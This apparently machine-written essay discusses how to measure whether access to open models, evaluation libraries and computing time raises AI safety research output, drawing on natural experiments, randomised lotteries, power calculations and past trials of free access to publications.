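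The original code often has many problems that a port could fix. Only 39 percent of the 31 safety benchmarks had code that ran without changes. Even when the code ran, experienced testers with four powerful graphics chips needed about two hours on average to debug and run it. Benchmarks whose code worked unchanged had more citations a day than those with no accessible code, but benchmarks whose code needed repairs had no significant advantage over that group. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if setup trouble deterred users.

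A port provides much of what a biological repository does. Contributors check that the new version scores within five percent of the original, which resembles a repository's certification. Users no longer have to ask the original authors for help, and the maintainers keep the code working after those authors have moved on. Users told Arcadia Impact that they still ran their own checks on some ports, so the benefit is incomplete.

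In the corresponding study, the treated units would be evaluations, each treated from the day the maintainers added its port. The library's public edit history records that day, so nobody has to infer it from later papers. The controls would be evaluations of similar age and subject that the maintainers had not yet ported. The maintainers added ports on many different dates, so the study would have far more separate events than the three tumour collections, although dozens of evaluations were already in the library at launch.

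The outcome is harder to measure. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* used citations and GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) because no central record shows which evaluations people run. A port can also change what people cite. Someone who used to cite the original paper may cite the library instead. Someone who runs 20 evaluations with 20 short commands may also cite all 20 papers after barely looking at the results. An economist would need to read the papers to separate those that only report a score from those that draw a conclusion from it.

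*Every Eval Ever* (2026) introduces a common format for evaluation results that also records the context needed to interpret each score. A shared database of results in this format could in principle show how often people ran an evaluation before and after its port. But a database that began in 2026 covers earlier years only if people upload their old results, and users of a maintained library may be more likely to do so than people with improvised code.

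Many of the ported evaluations also have little to do with safety. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) lists nine categories, including mathematics, coding and safeguards. If 120 evaluations were spread evenly across them, about 13 would test safeguards. Some others would count under a broader definition of safety research, but a study of safety evaluations alone would have a small sample.

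### How maintainers choose and date ports

The maintainers of Inspect Evals choose evaluations partly by how promising they seem. The *Technical Contribution Guide* gives priority to evaluations that other researchers already use or cite, that come from a well-known organisation and that are still difficult for leading models, and it gives lower priority to those from less prominent sources. Abbas and colleagues also try to fill gaps in the library's coverage, a criterion less closely related to an evaluation's popularity.

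Fixed effects would absorb lasting differences in fame, but the maintainers' preference for porting difficult evaluations creates another bias. Suppose two evaluations each appear in 20 papers a year. The maintainers expect models to master one of them soon, so they port the other. Models do master the first, and most researchers stop using it because every model gets nearly full marks. A year later, the ported evaluation still appears in 20 papers and the unported one in 5, a gap of 15 even if porting made no difference. An event study would not reveal this bias, because both evaluations appeared in the same number of papers before the port.

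A better control group would be evaluations that passed the same selection but had to wait to be ported. Until 2026, the maintainers posted public requests for evaluations they wanted someone to port, so they had already judged requested evaluations worth having before anyone ported them. They also organised volunteers into five-week groups of five to ten engineers under one manager. Comparing requested evaluations that were ported early with those ported later would resemble Williams's comparison of Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003.

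The order in which evaluations were ported still has to be unrelated to how promising they were. That may be true if the manager assigned them without regard to popularity, but volunteers who chose for themselves probably took famous evaluations first. Maintainers also score each proposed port by how hard it would be to implement, which is a concern because tidy code makes an evaluation both quicker to port and easier to use in its original form. Researchers could use the public requests and their dates to test whether earlier citations predict which evaluations volunteers completed first, the same kind of check that Williams ran on the genes.

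In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact asked the UK AI Security Institute to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff for the library. Instead, budget limits and a new tax requirement cut the library's staffing from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 1.2. Arcadia calculated that answering most contributors promptly would take at least 68 hours of engineering time. It expected to have fewer than 45, so it predicted a backlog. The tax requirement had nothing to do with how promising any evaluation was, so the staffing cut was plausibly accidental.

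Donors supplied the $50,000 that Arcadia Impact was seeking, so the predicted backlog may never have appeared. The prediction also comes from a fundraising appeal, so an economist would have to check it against how long each submission waited. Even a real delay would probably be too short to have a measurable effect. If an evaluation appears in two papers a month and porting it raises that to three, a one-month delay would mean only one fewer paper.

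On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Since then, contributors have kept the code in their own repositories, and the library has linked to a specific version of it. The maintainers changed the policy because the collection had grown too large to manage, so the date doesn't depend on the promise of any one evaluation. They asked people who were partway through porting an evaluation to finish in their own repository. Researchers could compare those unfinished ports with ports that the maintainers had accepted a few weeks earlier.

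Both groups are in the catalogue, so the comparison would estimate the benefit of central maintenance beyond that of being listed. Contributors who knew of the deadline could also have hurried to meet it. The sample would also be small. The library grew from more than 90 evaluations in September 2025 to more than 120 by the following May, or about four a month, so the two months before the deadline and the two months after it would each contain roughly eight evaluations.

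Evaluations depend on other people's code, and an update to that code can break them. Arcadia Impact reports that this happened when software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, moved to version 4.0.0. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* describes similar failures after a major update to OpenAI's programming library, in evaluations that did not specify an older version.

The companies did not time these updates to suit any particular evaluation. An economist could compare evaluations that an update broke with similar ones that didn't use the altered feature, tracking both before and after the update. Studying several updates on different dates would help rule out coincidence. The comparison would measure what users lose when an evaluation stops working, which is part of what a maintained library prevents.

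Authors who don't specify software versions may also neglect their evaluations in other ways, and those evaluations might have fallen out of use faster anyway. A capable user can often fix the fault in an hour, so the effect may be small among experts. Still, the timing is more convincing here than for ordinary ports, and an economist can find out which evaluations broke by running the old code with the new software.

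### How the events compare

The table rates events as strong, usable or weak, and none is strong. A strong event would give a credible estimate of the size of an effect, a usable one could show whether there is an effect of the kind stated, and a weak one could do neither reliably.

| Event | Treated units | Controls | Outcome | Premise most likely to fail | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA release, 2023 | Safety topics that need weights | Safety topics that need only prompting, plus the same split elsewhere | Papers per topic | Both kinds of topic would have grown alike despite ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Weak |
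| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Interpretability papers on Gemma 2 | Other papers on Gemma 2, and both kinds on similar models | Papers per month | Trends were parallel, which 34 days of earlier data can't show | Weak |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Interpretability papers on Gemma 3 | Other papers on Gemma 3, and both kinds on similar models | Papers per month | Researchers did not switch from the control models | Usable for choice of model |
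| Gemma 4 licence, 2026 | Jailbreak papers on Gemma | Other papers on Gemma, and both kinds on families with unchanged licences | Share of papers | Nothing but the licence changed | Weak |
| Codex withdrawal, 2023 | Researchers who relied on Codex | Users of other hosted models | Later papers | Researchers actually lost access | Weak |
| Ports to Inspect Evals | Evaluations ported early | Requested evaluations ported later | Papers that report a score | The order of ports was unrelated to promise | Usable for use of the evaluation |
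| End of code submissions, 2026 | Ports accepted just before | Ports unfinished at the deadline | Papers that report a score | Contributors did not hurry, and chance differences are small | Weak |
| Breaking software updates | Evaluations that stopped working | Similar evaluations that kept working | Papers that report a score | Neglected evaluations would not have faded anyway | Usable for loss of a working version |

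### Fast turnover and near substitutes

Mice and cell lines change slowly. Furman and Stern could follow papers for about 20 years because the deposited cells remained worth using. AI models are replaced much sooner. Gemma 2 had a successor after less than nine months, and Gemma 3 after less than thirteen. AI researchers publish faster than biologists, which partly makes up for this, but economists can't use a resource that loses its users within two years to measure an effect that takes ten years to build up, as the cell-line effect apparently did. If use of Gemma 3 falls in 2026, they also have to work out how much of the fall is due to Gemma 4.

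Other companies keep releasing models too. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, about one every 13 days, in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. At that rate, a study that compares the six months before a release with the six months after it would include about 27 other releases. Some would improve the control models, and others would attract users from both the treated and control models.

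DuPont's agreements were easier to study than open-weight model releases, partly because few other tools could replace a Cre-lox mouse. Someone who can't use a particular open-weight model can usually download another of similar ability. RedMonk (2026), an industry analyst firm, observes that nearly all the largest and best-performing open-weight models of 2026 came from China, with rare exceptions such as Nvidia's Nemotron. A new American model may therefore add little for a laboratory that is free to use Chinese models and much more for one whose funder prohibits them. If such prohibitions predate the release, a study could compare the two groups of laboratories in an exposure design.

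Evaluations also have substitutes. The list in UK AISI's *Evals* draws on both Inspect Evals and a separate collection called Inspect Harbor, so an evaluation that one library hasn't ported may be ready to run from another. Using such an evaluation as a control would make a port look less useful than it is. Papers can also belong to both the treated and control groups, because a team that develops a method on Gemma 3 may test it on two other models before publishing. If Gemma Scope 2 prompted that paper, the paper count for the control models rises too.

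*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that some interpretability and alignment research requires direct access to a model's parameters. But because open models are close substitutes for one another, even a perfect study could find that each of the 37 families, taken alone, has an effect close to zero. That model-by-model effect is what a funder needs to know when deciding whether to pay for one more open model. A government considering a ban needs to know the effect of losing all open models, and no past event has removed them all at once.

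## Designing access so that its effect can be measured

Nobody planned the events in the previous section as experiments, so anyone who studies them has to argue that the affected models or evaluations would otherwise have had similar outcomes to the unaffected ones. A funder that can't serve every applicant has to choose among them, and it can do so in a way that makes this argument unnecessary.

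### A lottery among qualified applicants

Suppose a funder has computing time for 100 laboratories and receives 300 applications. Reviewers judge 200 of the projects sound enough to support. The funder groups these applicants by subject and publication record, and a computer randomly selects half of each group to receive computing time. For the next two years, an economist counts everything that winners and losers publish, including work unrelated to the award.

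A lottery makes access unrelated to how promising the research is, as in the ideal experiment that Furman and Stern described, so economists don't need to assume parallel trends. But it can't ensure that a paper reflects real use of the resource, or that applicants who lose carry on as if the programme did not exist.

When a lottery allocates access among researchers who applied and passed review, the difference between the winners' and losers' average outcomes estimates the effect of offering them access. It doesn't measure the effect on people who never apply. Winners who never log in must still be counted as winners, because leaving them out would compare the keenest winners with all the losers. A lottery can also be used to allocate credits for a company's hosted models or permission to inspect a closed model.

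### How many researchers a lottery needs

Suppose qualified applicants average 2 safety papers a year, with a variance of 6. The variance is three times the mean because a few people publish far more than the rest. A standard formula gives the number of researchers needed:

researchers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ (extra papers)²

The 1.96 limits the false positive rate to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the stated size (its power).

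| Rise in output | Extra papers a year | Researchers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.3 | 1,047 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 262 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 66 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many researchers. The variance in paper counts matters just as much. If everyone published at the same average rate and papers arrived at random, the variance would be 2 instead of 6, and a study with 88 researchers per group could detect a 30 percent rise.

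Researchers' earlier output predicts much of the difference in their later output. If the correlation between the two is 0.7, adjusting for earlier output removes about half the variance (0.7² is 0.49) and reduces the required sample size from 262 to 134. A funder should therefore collect publication records before the draw.

### Journal articles opened at random

Economists and other researchers have already randomised access to published text. Free articles tend to be cited more than articles behind a subscription, and earlier studies routinely reported differences of 200 to 700 percent. This could be a selection effect if authors are more likely to post their best work.

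Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues (*Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations*, 2008) tested the effect of free access on 1,619 articles in 11 journals of the American Physiological Society. From January to April 2007, they made 247 randomly chosen articles free on publication. The other 1,372 required a subscription for the first year, as usual.

In the first six months, the free articles had 89 percent more full-text downloads and 23 percent more unique visitors than the others. After 9 to 12 months, 59 percent of the free articles had been cited at least once, compared with 63 percent of the others. Free access was estimated to reduce the number of citations by 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 19 percent fall to a 10 percent rise. That interval excludes any effect close to the earlier figures, at least in the first year.

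Harnad (2008), in *Davis et al's 1-year Study of Self-Selection Bias*, objected that the trial was too short and had no comparison group of articles that authors had posted themselves. Without such a group, the trial can't show that self-selection caused the large differences in earlier studies. The objection about time is weaker now that Davis (2011), in *Open access, readership, citations*, has extended the trial to 36 journals, with 712 free articles and 2,533 controls, and found no gain in citations within three years. But the physiology journals make all their articles free after a year, so their free articles and controls differed in access only during the first year.

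Davis suggests that most scientists who write papers work at universities that already subscribe, so the extra readers were mainly people who seldom publish. If so, the trial measured the effect of free access on researchers who mostly had access already. A computing lottery among laboratories with their own large clusters could give an equally uninformative null result. Downloads nearly doubled in the trial while citations stayed flat, so a funder shouldn't treat downloads as a measure of research.

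### Wikipedia articles posted at random

In *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) randomised the supply of a resource instead of its price. Doctoral students wrote 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked. Thompson and Hanley grouped the articles by author, branch of chemistry and type of topic, then posted a random half in January 2015 and held back the rest. The figures here come from the working paper on the NBER's conference site.

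"Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia" compared the wording of posted and unposted Wikipedia articles with papers in 50 leading chemistry journals, because scientists seemed unlikely to cite an encyclopedia. Three to nine months later, the papers' wording had moved closer to the posted articles than to the unposted ones. The difference was 0.12 points on a similarity scale from 0 to 100, or about one meaningful word in 830 by the paper's estimate. The wording shifted in introductions, results and conclusions, but not significantly in methods sections. Chemists may have described their work differently without doing different experiments, or nine months may have been too short for new experiments to be published.

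Papers cited in the posted articles gained about 21 percent more citations than those cited in the unposted articles, but the standard error was larger than the estimate. The abstract calls this causal evidence, while the main text more accurately calls it suggestive.

Wikipedia's editors rejected some of the posted articles or merged them into other pages, but Thompson and Hanley still analyzed every article in its original group. An economist studying an access lottery should likewise count winners who never log in as winners. Thompson and Hanley ran a second experiment with 45 econometrics articles, but it had little chance of detecting an effect because the chemistry pages had more than thirty times as many views. A funder could run a small pilot to check whether enough people will use a resource for a trial to work.

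### Applicants on either side of a cutoff

A funder that won't hold a lottery can still use regression discontinuity, which compares applicants who barely succeeded with those who barely failed. For example, if reviewers score every application and the funder supports those that score at least 70, an economist can later compare the output of applicants just above and just below 70.

In an invented example, scores are spread evenly from 50 to 90, and each extra point goes with 0.05 more papers a year regardless of funding.

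| | Rejected | Funded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average papers, all applicants | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Expected papers at a score of 70 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 |

The difference between all funded applicants and all rejected ones is 1.6, of which 1.0 is a selection effect. The remaining 0.6 is the effect of access, which appears as a jump at the funding cutoff.

That estimate applies to applicants near the cutoff. It is useful to a funder deciding whether to expand a programme slightly, but it doesn't show what the strongest applicants gained. It also fails if reviewers raise their favourites' scores from 69 to 70. Signs of this would include an unusual number of scores just above the cutoff, or a jump at the cutoff in how much applicants had published before applying.

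The design does not change who wins, so a programme that kept its scores can apply it to past rounds. But it needs more applicants. If only applicants within five points of the cutoff are comparable, a quarter of those in the example qualify. Finding 262 on each side would take about 2,100 applicants, and more once the economist also has to estimate how output rises with score.

### A random order for testbeds

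The maintainers of an evaluation library can't port everything at once. They could list 60 evaluations they intend to port, pair those of similar age and earlier use, and toss a coin to decide which of each pair goes first, rather than choosing partly by how promising each one seems, as Inspect Evals did. The waiting evaluations serve as controls until they are ported, and the library still ends up with all 60.

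The comparison estimates how much a port increases the use of evaluations that maintainers already consider worth having. With the mean and variance used above and 30 evaluations in each group, it could reliably detect only a rise of about 89 percent or more. Pairing evaluations by earlier use or pooling several years of ports would make smaller rises easier to detect. The estimate could be too high if ported evaluations draw use away from those still waiting.

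Inspect Evals no longer accepts code for new evaluations, but its maintainers could still randomize the order of repairs. When a software update breaks a dozen evaluations, they have to fix some before others, and choosing the order at random would let them measure how much use an evaluation loses while it is broken.

### Random help with an open resource

A funder cannot randomize access to a model that anyone can already download, but can randomly offer help with using it, such as two days of an engineer's time to set up interpretability tools.

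Suppose 20 percent of researchers use the tools without help and 50 percent use them when offered help. The group offered help publishes 0.18 more papers per person than the group that isn't. As in the comparison of lenient and strict patent examiners, dividing the difference in output by the difference in use gives the effect per extra user, which is 0.18 ÷ 0.30, or 0.6 papers. This holds only if the help raises output solely by getting people to use the tools.

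The 0.6 estimate applies only to people whom the offer persuades to use the tools. It leaves out those who would have used them anyway, who may benefit most, so this design can't measure the total effect of releasing a model. The estimate will also be too high if the engineer improves the researchers' other code. Giving the control group two days of help with unrelated software would reduce that problem.

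The average difference between the groups is small because most people do the same thing with or without the offer. Detecting a difference of 0.18 papers takes about 2,900 researchers per group, eleven times as many as a lottery would need if every winner got access and no loser did.

### Losers who find access elsewhere

Real lotteries fall between these extremes. Suppose 90 percent of winners use their computing time, while 40 percent of losers rent or borrow something equivalent. If computing time adds 0.6 papers per user, the groups differ by only 0.3 papers on average, and the study needs 1,047 researchers per group instead of 262.

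The 0.3 is still a correct estimate of what the programme adds, because the losers' other options are part of the counterfactual. Dividing it by the 50-point difference in use recovers the 0.6, the effect of computing on people who get it only if they win. A funder needs to survey the losers to distinguish a useless resource from one that researchers can easily replace.

A winner may also share an account with a colleague who lost the draw, which makes the estimated effect too small. Drawing whole laboratories instead of individuals prevents this but requires more people, because members of a laboratory tend to do well or badly together. With five researchers in each laboratory and a correlation of 0.2 between members' output, the number needed per group rises by a factor of 1.8, from 262 researchers to about 471, or 95 laboratories.

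Other effects cross between laboratories. Winners may release tools that losers use, or hire away the losers' students. To detect these effects, a funder can randomly assign research areas to different odds, drawing 80 percent of applicants in some areas and 20 percent in others. If losers publish less in areas where more of their rivals won, some of the winners' gain came at the losers' expense. This design needs many areas because each one counts as a single unit.

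### Fairness and the cost of delay

If applicants object that a lottery ignores merit, a funder can largely address this by guaranteeing access to the few proposals that reviewers agree are outstanding, rejecting the unsound ones, and holding the lottery among the rest. The result then applies only to that middle group. The funder can also give better proposals a higher chance, as long as the economist compares winners and losers who had the same odds.

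When capacity is fixed, a lottery gives access to as many people as any other method. It loses any benefit from reviewers choosing better than chance, but that benefit may be small among proposals they could hardly tell apart.

Withholding access is harder to justify when everyone could have it. If access adds 0.6 papers per researcher per year, making 262 researchers wait six months would mean about 79 fewer papers, although some may appear later. The loss could be greater in safety research if a delayed project would have found a flaw in a model that people are already using. A researcher who waits six months may also receive a model that is nearly obsolete.

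The two earlier randomised experiments limited these drawbacks. Thompson and Hanley posted the remaining articles when their experiment ended. Davis and colleagues told authors about the trial beforehand and let them opt out, but none opted out.

### Programmes that could host a study

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives US researchers computing time, data and credits for AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) says NAIRR's pilot has supported more than 800 research projects since 2024. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists interpretability, security and trust among the pilot's priorities, and Anthropic and OpenAI among its suppliers. Proposals go to review in roughly monthly batches. At least two reviewers read each one, and a committee matches the successful proposals to available resources.

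*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) explains that NAIRR publishes each successful applicant's name, affiliation, project title, abstract and allocation. Researchers can use this information to follow successful applicants, but not rejected ones. NSF's announcement mentions demand but doesn't give the number of applicants, so it doesn't show how oversubscribed the programme is.

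*National AI Researchers Have the Chance to Access San Diego Supercomputer Center* (Dillon, May 2024) reported that NAIRR's first awards went to 35 projects. Since then NAIRR has added about 27 projects a month. If a lottery decided every award, collecting 262 winners would take nearly ten months, or about four years if only one project in five concerned safety. NAIRR also offers start-up projects, whose capped amounts suit a lottery better than individually negotiated allocations. But these projects last at most three months and may be too small to change anyone's yearly output.

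In Canada's national computing competition, 702 projects received on average 31 percent of the graphics-chip time they requested (Digital Research Alliance of Canada, 2025). With a shortage like that, a funder could randomise amounts, giving some projects 20 percent of their request and others 40 percent. This would show the value of additional computing time, which is useful because most funders decide how much time to provide more often than whether to provide any.

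The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is much closer to the subject and clearly oversubscribed. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, of which the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If the institute had drawn the 60 at random from the shortlist, comparing them with the other 41 could have reliably detected only a rise of about 70 percent or more, assuming the same mean and variance as before. The awards also combine money, computing and expert advice, so the result would not isolate the effect of access.

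A cutoff study would also be difficult. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder in the coalition to score proposals by its own criteria, so there may be no single cutoff for funding. The cutoff for the shortlist involves far more applicants, but crossing it brought only four weeks of help with the proposal and a chance of funding. However, the application form asks for a link to an ORCID record (a researcher's permanent identifier), a Google Scholar page or a LinkedIn profile, so the institute could trace many rejected applicants' later papers. It should ask for explicit consent to do so.

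The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists the programme as closed and a similar one as unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Another of the institute's grant programmes received more than 300 applications, and external reviewers shortlisted 82 for 20 awards. If both programmes had chosen recipients from their shortlists by lottery, a combined analysis could have detected only a rise of about 51 percent or more, which is still large.

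Britain's AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers, offers a better opportunity to measure the effect of access because it is about to grow. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the government plans to make it twenty times larger by 2030 and has just published an initial evaluation. The new capacity will presumably arrive in stages. If qualified applicants were given access in random order at each stage, those still waiting would form a control group, and no computer would have to sit idle.

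AI companies that give outside researchers credits or special access could run the simplest lotteries, because credits come in standard amounts and a company's servers record who uses them. But a company has an interest in the result, and might prefer not to publish a finding that its credits made no difference. An outside economist should therefore hold the list of applicants, publish the planned analysis in advance, and make the draw.
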